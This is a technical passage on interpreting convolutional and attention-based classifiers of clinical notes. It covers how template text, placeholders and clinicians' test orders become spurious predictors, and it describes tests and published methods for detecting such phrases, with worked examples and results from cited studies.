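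The codes also caused a problem when Dai and Jonnagaddala used pretrained embeddings. In the Google News vectors, the nearest neighbours of "Q2" were "Q3", "Q1" and "Q4", with similarities of 0.93 to 0.97, so a filter can hardly distinguish one question from another. "Yes" was also among the words most similar to "No". Performance improved when they gave these words random vectors instead.

Template phrases can also become strong predictors. Cox, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Processing for Automated Classification of Cleft and Craniofacial Procedures*, trained random forests (large sets of decision trees) on 630 operative notes from one hospital. The highly weighted word pairs included "wish proceed" and "take operative", which look odd partly because the researchers had removed common words and reduced the others to their base forms. "Wish proceed", for example, was probably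 something like "wished to proceed" in the notes. Cox and colleagues suspect that the pairs reflect templates or surgeons' habits rather than surgical technique, but they did not test how much the predictions depend on these pairs.

A copied sentence may be out of date, for example if it mentions a suspected diagnosis that later tests ruled out. Copying can also put the same sentence in several notes about one patient. If those notes are split between the training and test data, a network can improve its test score just by recognising the patient. Gehrmann and colleagues avoided this by keeping all of a patient's notes in the same part of the data.

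Cahoon and colleagues wrote a program to remove template text and copied text. Where possible, it uses the record system's log of which template or earlier note the text came from. MIMIC-III has no such log, so there the program counts repetitions. It treats a sentence or paragraph of at least 50 characters as template text if it occurs in more than five patients' notes, and as copied text if it occurs more than once for the same patient.

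In a sample of 1,000 patients from Stanford's hospitals, the program removed 47.3% of the text. Across several tasks, the F1 scores of language models and embedding-based classifiers changed by −0.011 to +0.018. The models evidently did not need the removed text, but they may still have used it when it was there. This kind of cleaning also leaves short headings in place. Boag and colleagues handled headings by replacing every phrase in capital letters with a single token.

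### Placeholders

Before hospitals share notes, they usually replace names, dates and places with placeholders. A CNN learns an embedding for a placeholder just as it does for a word. In a hypothetical example, "transferred from" followed by a placeholder for a hospital name might predict death, because smaller hospitals send their sickest patients elsewhere.

*Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) measured how replacing diagnosis terms with placeholders affects text classifiers. The replacement should have made the diagnosis harder to identify, but accuracy on patient summaries rose from 0.491 to 0.525. Deleting the terms instead gave an accuracy of 0.495. The placeholders probably helped because their number and position show how often and where the diagnosis came up. Max-pooling would discard the number, but a filter could still respond to a placeholder together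 with the words next to it.

Placeholders do not always matter this much. *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (2026) compared original documents with versions whose personal details were redacted or replaced with realistic substitutes. Diagnosis coding accuracy changed by at most one percentage point. Personal details probably reveal less about a diagnosis than the places where its name was removed.

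### Tests and treatments that reveal a suspicion

A phrase can predict a condition because a clinician already suspected the condition. For example, in the model that Gehrmann and colleagues compared with the CNN, "Ethanol Measurement" was one of the most important concepts for predicting alcohol abuse, ahead of "Alcohol Abuse" itself. Doctors measure a patient's blood alcohol when they have some reason to, so the test is informative even if the result is negative.

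Whether such a phrase is misleading depends on how the label is defined. In the same study, an antidepressant prescription was enough for a positive depression label, so the drug's name was direct evidence. It would be much weaker evidence under a stricter definition, since doctors also prescribe some antidepressants for pain.

The problem is more serious when a model has to predict something that clinicians don't yet know. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million hospital admissions using only administrative data, including the charges from the first day. The AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case higher than a random negative one, was 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.82 for a long stay and 0.71 for readmission within 30 days. These results are close to those published for models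 with access to the full record. A model can therefore predict these outcomes quite well from what clinicians decide to do. This makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that the full-record models work the same way.

A model that repeats clinicians' decisions may be of little use to them. *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (2023) describes a sepsis algorithm that did well on past records but worse in prospective use. One evaluation's senior author said a key input had been orders for antibiotics, which doctors give once they suspect an infection.

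*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) distinguishes inputs that reflect clinicians' judgment from information that enters the record too late. An unplanned lactate test may already be in the record when the model makes its prediction, so the model can legitimately use it. The paper recommends tracing where such inputs come from and testing the model on the period before clinicians show signs of having recognised the problem. For late information, the remedy is to use only what the record contained at the time of the prediction.

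Information recorded late can make a prediction trivial. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025) gives the example of predicting death in hospital from codes that include brain death, which staff finalise only after the stay. Free text can reveal the outcome more subtly. *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) warns that progress notes may contain planning language before a patient's formal discharge, and that removing explicit discharge terms does not reliably remove indirect cues.

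### Accompanying conditions

Some phrases, such as those for bypass operations on the list for advanced heart disease, describe things that often accompany the target condition but do not define it. Gehrmann and colleagues had 275 positive and 1,335 negative notes for this condition. If a bypass phrase occurred in 40% of the positive notes and 15% of the negative ones (invented percentages), it would appear in 110 positive and about 200 negative notes. A note with the phrase would then have a 35% chance of being positive, compared with 17% for notes in general. Counting the phrase as evidence would therefore make the network more accurate, even though almost two thirds of the notes that contain it would be negative.

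The label definitions are a good place to look for misleading phrases, because they often list evidence that is not sufficient for a label. A mention of abdominal obesity in the physical examination did not count as obesity, and past marijuana use did not count as substance abuse.

Language models make the same kind of error. *Spurious Correlations and Beyond* (Sakib, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gave several models the social history sections of clinical notes and asked whether the patients used drugs. When the notes documented no drug use, Llama-3.1-70B still inferred it for 66.21% of patients who drank, compared with 28.83% of the others. Asking the model to reason step by step, with examples, lowered the figure for drinkers to 33.79%. A smaller model trained on such notes made the error for 32.41% of drinkers and 12.16% of the others, so training on the task did not remove the association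 either.

### How asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients

In the 1990s, a research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. One model learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) explains that these patients usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

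The rule therefore described the data accurately, but a hospital that used it to decide admissions might send patients with asthma home, without the care that had protected them. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned.

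Caruana and colleagues later trained a more transparent model on 14,199 of these patients. It adds up a separate curve for each of 46 features, plus a few for pairs of features, so a doctor can inspect each one. It again predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The researchers suspect that the last two groups, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. Another curve showed a lower risk for patients without a blood urea nitrogen test, probably because doctors don't order it for patients who seem healthy.

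These models used tables of patient data, but a text CNN could learn the same pattern from the phrase "history of asthma". The phrase would look reasonable in a ranking of n-grams for predicting death from pneumonia. Only the filter's negative output weight would show that the phrase lowers the predicted risk.

### Reading the phrase in context

The easiest test is to read the phrase in the notes where it occurs. An n-gram's activation is the same in every note, so finding its typical uses requires a random sample. The sample should include notes with and without the condition, and only notes in which the filter pooled the phrase. For each note, the reader records whether the phrase refers to the patient, is negated, describes the present, and looks like template text.

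The sample need not be large to reveal a common problem. If none of $n$ random occurrences has a given problem, the true share could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

at a confidence level of 95%. That is about 14% after 20 occurrences and 6% after 50. The sample should also cover different parts of the notes, because wording varies between them. In *Before the Labels*, 83.6% of the passages from discharge summaries were unmodified, compared with 49.9% of those from sections on the present illness.

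A person reading the notes can learn what the clinicians meant by the phrase, but not how much it affects the network's predictions or whether another hospital uses it the same way.

### Comparing label rates within each template

If a template explains why a phrase predicts the label, the phrase should stop predicting it among notes that use the same template. In an invented example, 1,000 discharge summaries come from two wards. The medical ward's template usually includes the line "Consciousness: Alert", while the surgical ward's rarely does. Alcohol abuse is also more common on the medical ward.

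| Template | Notes with the phrase | Alcohol abuse | Notes without it | Alcohol abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 320 | 80 (25%) | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| Surgical | 60 | 3 (5%) | 540 | 27 (5%) |
| Both | 380 | 83 (22%) | 620 | 47 (8%) |

In the whole collection, alcohol abuse is almost three times as common in notes with the phrase as in notes without it. But among notes that use the same template, it is equally common with or without the phrase. The phrase predicts alcohol abuse only because it shows which ward the patient was on.

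With many templates, it helps to combine the comparisons into one number. The Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio does this:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{\sum_t a_t d_t / n_t}{\sum_t b_t c_t / n_t}$$

For template $t$, $a_t$ and $b_t$ count the positive and negative notes that contain the phrase, $c_t$ and $d_t$ count those that don't, and $n_t$ is the total number of notes. In the example, the odds ratio is 3.4 if we ignore the templates and exactly 1 if we account for them.

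Many data sets don't record which template a note used. In MIMIC-III, one could use the frequency rule of Cahoon and colleagues to find long template passages, then group notes by the passages they share. If a patient has several notes, counting patients is better than counting notes, because copied text would otherwise count several times.

A link that remains after the split may still be spurious, for instance because two doctors use the same template differently and see different patients. Small groups also make the rates unreliable. Only three patients on the invented surgical ward have both the condition and the phrase in their notes, so a few more would double the rate. Splitting can also hide a useful phrase if the template depends on the diagnosis. For example, almost every patient on an addiction ward might be positive, whether or not their notes contain the phrase.

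This test also does not involve the network. Even if the link vanishes, the network may use the phrase as a marker for the ward, which would improve its predictions at this hospital until somebody changed the template.

### Editing the notes

Deleting the phrase from notes that contain it, or inserting it into notes that don't, shows whether it affects predictions. Adding "Father had a history of etoh abuse" to the invented note about a broken wrist raises the filter's pooled value from 0 to 3.6 and the predicted probability of alcohol abuse from 0.12 to 0.83. No doctor would change the diagnosis because of this sentence, so the edit exposes an error without a labelled test set.

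Edits that preserve meaning are useful for the same reason. Removing "any history of" from "Patient denies any history of etoh abuse" hardly changes the sentence's meaning but lowers the probability from 0.83 to 0.27.

Sakib and colleagues deleted mentions of alcohol from patients' notes to test whether those mentions caused their models' errors. The deletion reduced the share of drinkers for whom Llama-3.1-70B inferred drug use from 66.21% to 55.17%, so the mentions do affect its predictions. But the rate for patients who did not drink was 28.83%, so deletion closed only about 30% of the gap between the two groups. The rest must have another cause, perhaps other words that are more common in the notes of people who drink. For the smaller model trained on the task, deletion closed about 27% of the gap.

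Replacing a word barely changes the length of the text. In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B about 16 diseases for which the patient's gender is not diagnostic evidence. They changed one gender word in the prompt and left the discharge summary as it was. The answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease. The rate was highest for hypertension and was 35.1% for diabetes.

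The experiment with hidden diagnosis terms shows that the method of deleting a phrase can affect the result. A placeholder may become a new cue, and removing the words joins the text on either side and creates new n-grams, so trying both is a simple precaution. Deleting a phrase that the model relies on can also have little effect if the note contains other phrases with the same meaning.

Even a large change in the prediction after deleting a phrase shows only that the network uses the phrase. Deleting "EtOH abuse" from a drinker's clinical note should change the prediction. Judging whether the phrase is a good reason for the prediction requires medical knowledge.

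### Disabling the filter

Deleting a suspicious phrase and disabling a filter that pools it can give different results, because other filters may pool the same phrase and the disabled filter may also pool other phrases. If deletion changes many predictions but disabling the filter changes few, other filters probably respond to the phrase as well. If disabling the filter has the larger effect, the network relies on other n-grams from the same filter, and the suspicious phrase may account for little of the filter's effect.

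As with the filters that responded to gender or people's names, this test needs to be run with randomly chosen filters as a control and without refitting the output layer. Accuracy on notes from the same hospital can't show whether to keep the filter.

### Trying another hospital

Testing a model at another hospital is the most direct way to find out whether its phrases are local. In *Why Do Self-Harm Prediction Models Struggle to Generalise?*, Chen, Conway and colleagues (2026) studied a model from the Royal Melbourne Hospital that detects self-harm from the short notes emergency department staff write when a patient arrives. Its area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC) fell from 0.85 in Melbourne to 0.78 at Latrobe Regional Health, which serves a mostly rural part of the same Australian state. On these data, a perfect model would score 1 and guessing would score about 0.01 to 0.02.

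To find the cause, they selected the words and phrases most useful for predicting self-harm at each hospital and compared them:

| Length | Selected in Melbourne | Selected in Latrobe | Selected at both | Similarity of the hospitals' text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 472 | 365 | 213 | 0.822 |
| Two words | 701 | 460 | 156 | 0.628 |
| Three words | 637 | 426 | 136 | 0.473 |

(The last column is the cosine similarity between the hospitals' average word or phrase weights, where 1 means identical proportions.)

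The phrases selected in Latrobe included 45% of the single words selected in Melbourne but only 21% of the trigrams. Longer phrases seem to depend more on local wording, so filters that respond to trigrams may transfer poorly between sites. A CNN's embeddings might help by giving similar phrases similar activations, but the study did not test a CNN. Latrobe also had fewer cases of self-harm, so some phrases may be missing from its list for lack of data.

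The phrases specific to Latrobe included "under section 351", which refers to a police power in the state's mental health law, while those specific to Melbourne included "recent social stressors" and "recent relationship breakdown". Melbourne, unlike Latrobe, had an emergency mental health team trained to assess such problems. The phrases partly reflect who brings patients in and who examines them, even though a clinician would accept them all as relevant to self-harm.

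A classifier can score lower at a new hospital even when its phrases transfer well, so it helps to compare it with one trained on that hospital's own notes. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (Chen, Rajaram and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model screens the notes and extracts evidence, and a simple classifier then makes the decision. Its AUPRC was 0.887 in Melbourne and 0.884 in Latrobe, but only 0.816 at Sunshine Hospital, also in Melbourne. Training the final classifier on Sunshine's own notes raised this only to 0.824, so where that classifier was trained explains little of the difference. Self-harm was rarer at Sunshine, which tends to lower the AUPRC, and the notes may have been harder to classify.

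Language models trained on one hospital's notes can lose accuracy elsewhere too. *Comorbidity Classification from Clinical Free-Text using Large Language Models* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.92 on notes from a sleep clinic in Bern and 0.88 on American discharge summaries. The clinic's notes often list other illnesses together in a section on risk factors, and the model may have learned to rely on this. Accuracy can vary widely even within one health system. In *GS-BrainText* (2026), the F1 score of a program that reads brain scan reports ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 across Scottish health boards.

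A single score from another hospital doesn't identify which phrases affected it. Identifying them requires repeating the earlier tests there, starting with how often each phrase occurs and how often patients have the condition when it does. Differences in patients, labels and definitions can also change the score.

Some misleading phrases would pass this test. If other hospitals also send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, "history of asthma" will predict survival in their records too. To notice the problem, someone has to know how the hospitals treat these patients and ask what would happen if the model's predictions changed that treatment.

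## Methods that tie predictions to phrases more directly

Deleting a phrase or comparing templates helps only once someone suspects the phrase. Several groups have looked for a better starting point than a plain ranking of n-grams. They mostly used the same kind of one-layer network, so the formulas for activations and contributions still help in judging their explanations.

### Replacing the filters with a list of phrases

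Dubey, Peluso and colleagues (2020), in *Model Reduction of Shallow CNN Model for Reliable Deployment of Information Extraction*, approximated a CNN that reads cancer pathology reports and identifies where in the body the tumour began. They had 825 reports from five American cancer registries, covering six tumour sites. The CNN had 128 filters each of widths 3, 4 and 5, so it turned every report into 384 pooled values. Their method has five steps:

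1. List the n-grams of three to five words that occur in at least three reports. There were 33,814.
2. Describe each report $x$ by a vector $t(x)$, with a 1 for every listed n-gram that it contains and a 0 for every other.
3. Find the matrix $A$ of non-negative weights that best reproduces the pooled values $p(x)$ from $t(x)$:

$$\min_{A \ge 0} \; \sum_{i=1}^{825} \left\| A\, t(x_i) - p(x_i) \right\|^2$$

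4. Add up each n-gram's weights over the 384 filters, and keep the 3,000 n-grams with the highest totals.
5. Train a new classifier on the reduced representation.

In tenfold cross-validation, the CNN and the reduced model both had an accuracy of 0.87. Two earlier methods based on n-gram counts had reached 0.80 with 6,855 n-grams and 0.82 with 2,000. Dubey and colleagues conclude that less than a tenth of the n-grams are enough to match the CNN.

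They also write that the method discards "spurious" connections, meaning weak links between an n-gram and the filters. Clinically misleading phrases can still stay on the list. For example, a template heading that strongly activates many filters has a high total, so the method keeps it.

The approximation is imperfect because a pooled value is a maximum, while the linear map computes a sum. Suppose one note contains "history of etoh" (1.4 on the invented alcohol filter), another contains "of etoh abuse" (3.6), and a third contains both. The pooled values are 1.4, 3.6 and 3.6. If these are the only two trigrams on the list, the best weights are about 0.93 and 3.13, which give 0.93, 3.13 and 4.07 for the three notes. None of these matches the pooled value, even though the filter's real scores for both trigrams are easy to compute.

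Non-negative weights suit max-pooling in one respect, since adding an n-gram to a report can never lower a pooled value. But they cannot show that a word lowers a filter's score. If "denies" does this, the n-grams containing it get small weights, and step 4 then tends to remove them. Dubey and colleagues also tried lasso regression, which allows negative weights, but it did not produce an accurate sparse model. They suspect it overfitted by letting weights cancel each other out.

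The totals in step 4 also leave out the output weights, and because filters have no common scale, a filter with large activations contributes more to the totals than one with small activations. The equation has no constant term, so if a filter pools at least 2 from every report, a heading that occurs in every report may get a large weight to reproduce that 2, even if the filter never pools the heading. With 33,814 weights per filter and only 825 reports, the data cannot separate the effects of n-grams that always occur together.

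Equal accuracy does not show that the two models reach their predictions in the same way, or even that they make the same predictions. With an accuracy of 0.87, each model misclassified about 107 of the 825 reports. If no report was misclassified by both, the models disagreed on more than 200. Dubey and colleagues do not report how often the models agreed.

The new classifier is a kind of Gaussian process, which compares reports with a radial basis function kernel:

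$$k(u, v) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|u - v\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the representations of two reports, and $\ell$ sets how quickly their similarity falls with distance. The effect of a phrase therefore depends on the rest of the report, so even the "reduced" model has no single output weight for it. Giving the same classifier 3,000 n-grams chosen without the CNN would have been a useful control. The two earlier methods used a different classifier, so their choice of n-grams may explain little of their lower accuracy.

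This method would give a clinician fewer phrases to check, but it would not identify which ones are spurious. The exact contributions of the pooled n-grams would also explain the CNN's predictions more accurately.

### Measuring whether a simpler model agrees

In *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021) built a "proxy" to imitate a version of the attention network that Mullenbach and colleagues had trained, and compared the outputs of the two models. For each diagnosis or procedure code, the proxy uses a linear regression to predict the network's log-probability from the words in a discharge summary. They fitted it without using the correct codes. For comparison, they also trained a logistic regression only on the correct codes.

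| Agreement with the network on test notes | Proxy | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.794 | −0.195 |
| AUC, averaged over codes | 0.980 | 0.734 |
| F1, pooled over codes | 0.416 | 0.353 |

The proxy ranks the notes for a code much as the network does, but it reproduces the network's yes-or-no decisions far less well. Wood-Doughty and colleagues think this is mainly because the proxy's outputs are not proper probabilities, so a cut-off of 0.5 is not well suited to them. They suggest checking whether the two models agree on a patient before using the proxy to explain that patient's prediction.

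The proxy can still agree with the network for different reasons. If "fibrillation" and "coumadin" (a blood thinner) usually occur in the same notes, the proxy may put its weight on one while the network relies on the other. But the proxy's weights have signs and apply to every note, so a negative weight for "asthma" in a model of pneumonia deaths would be immediately visible. A doctor would still have to recognise that the weight is a problem, and a proxy that uses single words cannot show which phrase is responsible.

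It is unclear whether doctors find such explanations more convincing. Wood-Doughty and colleagues replaced the physician with a classifier trained on Mullenbach and colleagues' ratings. The classifier was right 67.2% of the time, and approved 65 of the proxy's 99 explanations and 48 of the network's. But when the researchers allowed for its uncertainty, the ranges overlapped heavily (39 to 59 for the proxy and 34 to 52 for the network). By contrast, *Medical Codes Prediction from Clinical Notes* (2022) studied another coding model and judged attention a more viable source of text snippets than a distilled model.

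### Retrieving similar cases from the training data

*Exemplar Auditing for Multi-Label Biomedical Text Classification* (Schmaltz and Beam, 2020) used a CNN's filters to find earlier cases instead of summarising the filters. The main network assigned codes from the 50 most common to MIMIC-III discharge summaries. It was an ordinary max-pooling CNN with 3,100 filters, apart from some fine-tuning.

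They first give each word a score for each code. In a simplified form, the score of the word at position $t$ is

$$\text{score}_k(t) = \beta_k + \sum_{j \,:\, \text{filter } j \text{'s pooled n-gram covers } t} W_{kj}\, p_j$$

They compute one such score for the code and one against it, and subtract. Unlike the position scores that Mullenbach and colleagues used for their max-pooling CNN, this formula includes the activations, but it gives every word in a pooled n-gram the whole contribution. If the invented alcohol filter pools "denies etoh abuse", the word "denies" gets the same 1.0 as "etoh" and "abuse", although its slot score is −2.5.

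Each word also has a vector of 6,200 numbers. Half of them are the filters' average activations on the n-grams around the word, and the other half are the pooled values of the whole note. For a predicted code, the method takes the vector of a high-scoring word and looks for the closest vector in each of four groups of training cases: true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. It then converts the four distances $d_1, \dots, d_4$ into shares that add up to 1:

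$$r_g = \frac{e^{-d_g}}{\sum_{h=1}^{4} e^{-d_h}}$$

If a new case is equally close to all four groups, each share is 0.25. A high share for the true positives should mean that the prediction is reliable, and the results on test notes support this:

| When to accept a predicted code | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.765 | 0.586 |
| The closest case is a true positive | 0.784 | 0.501 |
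| The same, with a share above 0.4 | 0.871 | 0.208 |
| The same, with a share above 0.6 | 0.984 | 0.018 |

The strictest rule is almost always right but finds fewer than 2% of the codes. Schmaltz and Beam intend the method mainly to help people examine predictions, not as a better classifier.

In one of their examples, the network assigned the code for long-term use of anticoagulants to a note with the words "atrial fibrillation on coumadin", but the hospital's coders had not. An n-gram ranking would have shown only the phrase, whereas this method also retrieved two training notes with nearly the same wording. One had the code, but the slightly closer match did not. The phrase is clearly relevant but does not determine the label, perhaps because the coders were inconsistent.

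Retrieval can expose a spurious phrase if the phrase fails to predict the label in some training notes. The retrieved text may also show that the phrase comes from a template or refers to a relative. But if the phrase predicts the label throughout the training hospital's notes, the closest cases will mostly be true positives, and the method will make the phrase look more trustworthy. Adding labelled notes from a second hospital to the database might solve this, though Schmaltz and Beam did not try it.

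A recent successor uses the retrieved cases to adjust the model's confidence. Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, places a layer of CNN filters on top of a language model and replaces the softmax function with

$$P(k) = \frac{(2+q)^{d\, s_k}}{\sum_l (2+q)^{d\, s_l}}$$

Here $q$ counts how many training cases in a row, starting from the nearest, the model classified correctly and gave the same class as the new text. $d$ falls from 1 to 0 as the new text gets further from the training data, and when it reaches 0, all classes are equally probable.

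Schmaltz trained this layer on film reviews and accepted only predictions that passed a strict reliability test. With the language model Phi-3.5, about 68% of predictions on new film reviews passed, and 99% of those were correct. On social media posts, fewer than 2% passed, and all of those were correct. With an ordinary softmax, a similar CNN layer and a cut-off of 0.95, about 10% of predictions on the posts passed, but only 85% of those were correct.

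The experiments did not include clinical text, but the method might similarly leave notes from an unfamiliar hospital unclassified. It compares whole documents, so it would not identify the phrase responsible. A familiar template could even raise the confidence by making a new note resemble the training notes.

### Attention over n-grams

Attention replaces max-pooling with a weighted average. Let $c_i$ be the list of all the filters' activations at position $i$, after any non-linear function. In Mullenbach and colleagues' network, each code $k$ has a vector $u_k$ that determines the attention weights:

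$$\alpha_{ki} = \frac{e^{u_k \cdot c_i}}{\sum_l e^{u_k \cdot c_l}}, \qquad s_k = \beta_k + \sum_i \alpha_{ki}\,(W_k \cdot c_i)$$

Because every attention weight is positive, all n-grams can now influence the score, not only the pooled ones. In the second formula, an n-gram's contribution is $\alpha_{ki}(W_k \cdot c_i)$, which differs from its attention weight. Suppose one phrase has an attention weight of 0.6 and a value of −1 for $W_k \cdot c_i$, while another has 0.3 and 4. The first lowers the score by 0.6 and the second raises it by 1.2, but a display of attention weights would show the first phrase twice as prominently.

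Lovelace, Hurley and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Prediction of Adverse Outcomes Using Clinical Notes*, used attention in a CNN that predicts what happens to patients after they leave intensive care. They had 45,260 stays from MIMIC-III and joined each patient's notes into one text of up to 8,000 words. The filters were one to three words wide. They compared attention with max-pooling for two kinds of embeddings, word2vec and StarSpace, which they trained with the patients' diagnosis codes. These are the AUCs:

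| Outcome | Max-pooling, word2vec | Attention, word2vec | Max-pooling, StarSpace | Attention, StarSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to intensive care in the same hospital stay | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Return within 30 days | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Death in hospital | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Death within 30 days | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Attention helped with word2vec but made almost no difference with StarSpace, so the main reason to use it would be its explanations. Lovelace and colleagues drew word clouds of the phrases with the most attention, for single patients and for the 5% with the highest predicted risk. For returns to intensive care, the clouds featured liver disease, heart disease and phrases like "multiple admissions". For deaths, they featured cancer and end-of-life care.

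One patient's cloud included "cmo", for "comfort measures only", meaning the staff had stopped trying to prolong the patient's life. Lovelace and colleagues call this an obvious case and take it as a sign that the network focuses on the right text. But the phrase also records what the staff already expected, so they would learn nothing new from the prediction. Attention showed which phrase the network used, but seeing the problem still required asking what the model was for.

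The clouds also don't show whether each phrase raises or lowers the predicted risk. A comparison with low-risk patients would have helped, because phrases that get a lot of attention in both groups may be poor indicators of risk. Lovelace and colleagues describe no such comparison, and they interpreted the clouds themselves.

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights are explanations. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights often did not correlate with gradient measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that the answer depends on how explanation is defined, and that the alternative weights did poorly in a simple diagnostic test. Lovelace and colleagues side with Wiegreffe and Pinter, arguing that other weights might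 have worked but the network learned these. In *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019) concluded that attention was critical for competitive performance, but that its value as support for predictions was much less clear.

For a one-layer CNN with a linear output, the exact contributions avoid much of this dispute and would be a better basis for a word cloud than the attention weights.

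### One filter for each phrase?

Hu, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *An explainable CNN approach for medical codes prediction from clinical text*, make a stronger claim about the filters themselves. They argue that each filter responds to one "informative snippet", meaning a group of phrases with similar embeddings, such as "large mucus plug" and "big mucus plug". A network then needs enough filters to cover the snippets for every code. Their design, SWAM (Shallow and Wide Attention convolutional Mechanism), has a single layer of 500 filters, each four words wide. They tested it with attention and with max-pooling on the 50 most common codes in MIMIC-III:

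| Network | F1, averaged over codes | F1, pooled over codes | Precision of the top five codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mullenbach and colleagues, attention | 0.532 | 0.614 | 0.609 |
| SWAM, attention | 0.593 | 0.648 | 0.625 |
| SWAM, max-pooling | 0.603 | 0.652 | 0.620 |

Attention seems to add little here, since the max-pooling version did about as well. The comparison also omits the max-pooling CNN that Mullenbach and colleagues tested on the same codes. Their tuning also led to 500 filters of width 4, and that network scored 0.576, 0.625 and 0.620. SWAM's advance is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

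Hu and colleagues tested the importance of width by training a version with only 50 filters, which had a precision of zero for five of the 50 codes. With 500 filters, four of these codes reached an average precision of 0.53, while "Anemia, unspecified" stayed at zero. When they shuffled the training data and retrained the narrow network, three of the five codes recovered and two others failed. The phrases a small network learns evidently depend partly on chance, so a phrase missing from its rankings may still be a good predictor.

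These results show that more filters help with some codes, but they don't show that each filter matches one snippet, because the snippets Hu and colleagues examined came from the attention weights, which combine all the filters. Evidence from single filters suggests otherwise. Jacovi and colleagues found two separate patterns in one filter, and four filters in Ayers and colleagues' network matched the same blacklist entry.

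The failure on "Anemia, unspecified" involves a code that applies only when the note gives no specific cause. More than 50 other codes describe anaemia with a specific cause, so the word "anemia" is not enough to identify the right one. Hu and colleagues regard such reasoning from missing information as a blind spot of current models, but a linear output layer can express it. For example, if the output constant is −1 and the weights are 2 for an anaemia filter and −2 for an iron-deficiency filter, a note that activates only the anaemia filter (at 1) scores 1, and a note that activates both (at 1) scores −1. The difficulty is probably learning filters for dozens of causes, many of them rare.

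SWAM would display a spurious phrase if that phrase received the most attention, and it offers no way to recognise that the phrase is spurious. For example, "anemia" would look like convincing evidence for the unspecified anemia code, even if the patient's note names the cause elsewhere.

### Sparse features in newer coding models

Most recent coding models are transformers, where attention can be harder to read. Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, give the example of a model that highlighted the word "and" for a wound infection after surgery. Since the vector for "and" also reflects the surrounding text, they used a sparse autoencoder to split each word's vector $x$ into a few features:

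$$x \approx \sum_i f_i h_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $h_i$ is its direction. One feature in the vector for "and" concerned wounds that fail to heal, which would explain the highlight.

To measure a feature's effect, they subtracted $f_i h_i$ from the vector and recorded how the predicted probabilities changed. Ideally, this would lower the probability of the most likely code and leave the others alone. The ratio of the two changes was 0.326 when they removed features from highlighted words and 0.316 when they removed the words entirely, so the gain in precision was small.

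Two medical experts took an intruder test like the one in *SPINE*. They found the unrelated word for 49% of features from one kind of autoencoder and 56% from another, compared with 44% for a random encoder. With about 100 judgements per method, neither autoencoder is clearly better than the random encoder statistically.

A feature could capture a template cue spread over many harmless words, which a list of highlighted words would miss. But the method's feature descriptions could mislead, because each one includes the codes whose probabilities depend most on the feature. If a surgical ward's template helped to predict wound infections, the template feature's description would include "wound infection", and the feature might look like a medical concept. A reader should judge the feature by the words and passages that activate it.

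*DILA* (2024) builds such features into the attention step and uses one table to link every feature to every code, so a reader can inspect the links without first choosing a patient. *Glyph* (2026) extends the approach beyond text by combining medical images, reports and laboratory results in one representation. It uses 8,192 features per autoencoder.

Another approach is to train attention weights to match passages that people have marked as evidence. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) examines coding models trained this way. The training may steer a model away from template text, but it also makes attention a less independent check, since the highlights will tend to look reasonable even if the model still uses other cues. A deletion test, which Li and colleagues call a measure of comprehensiveness, would help show whether it does.
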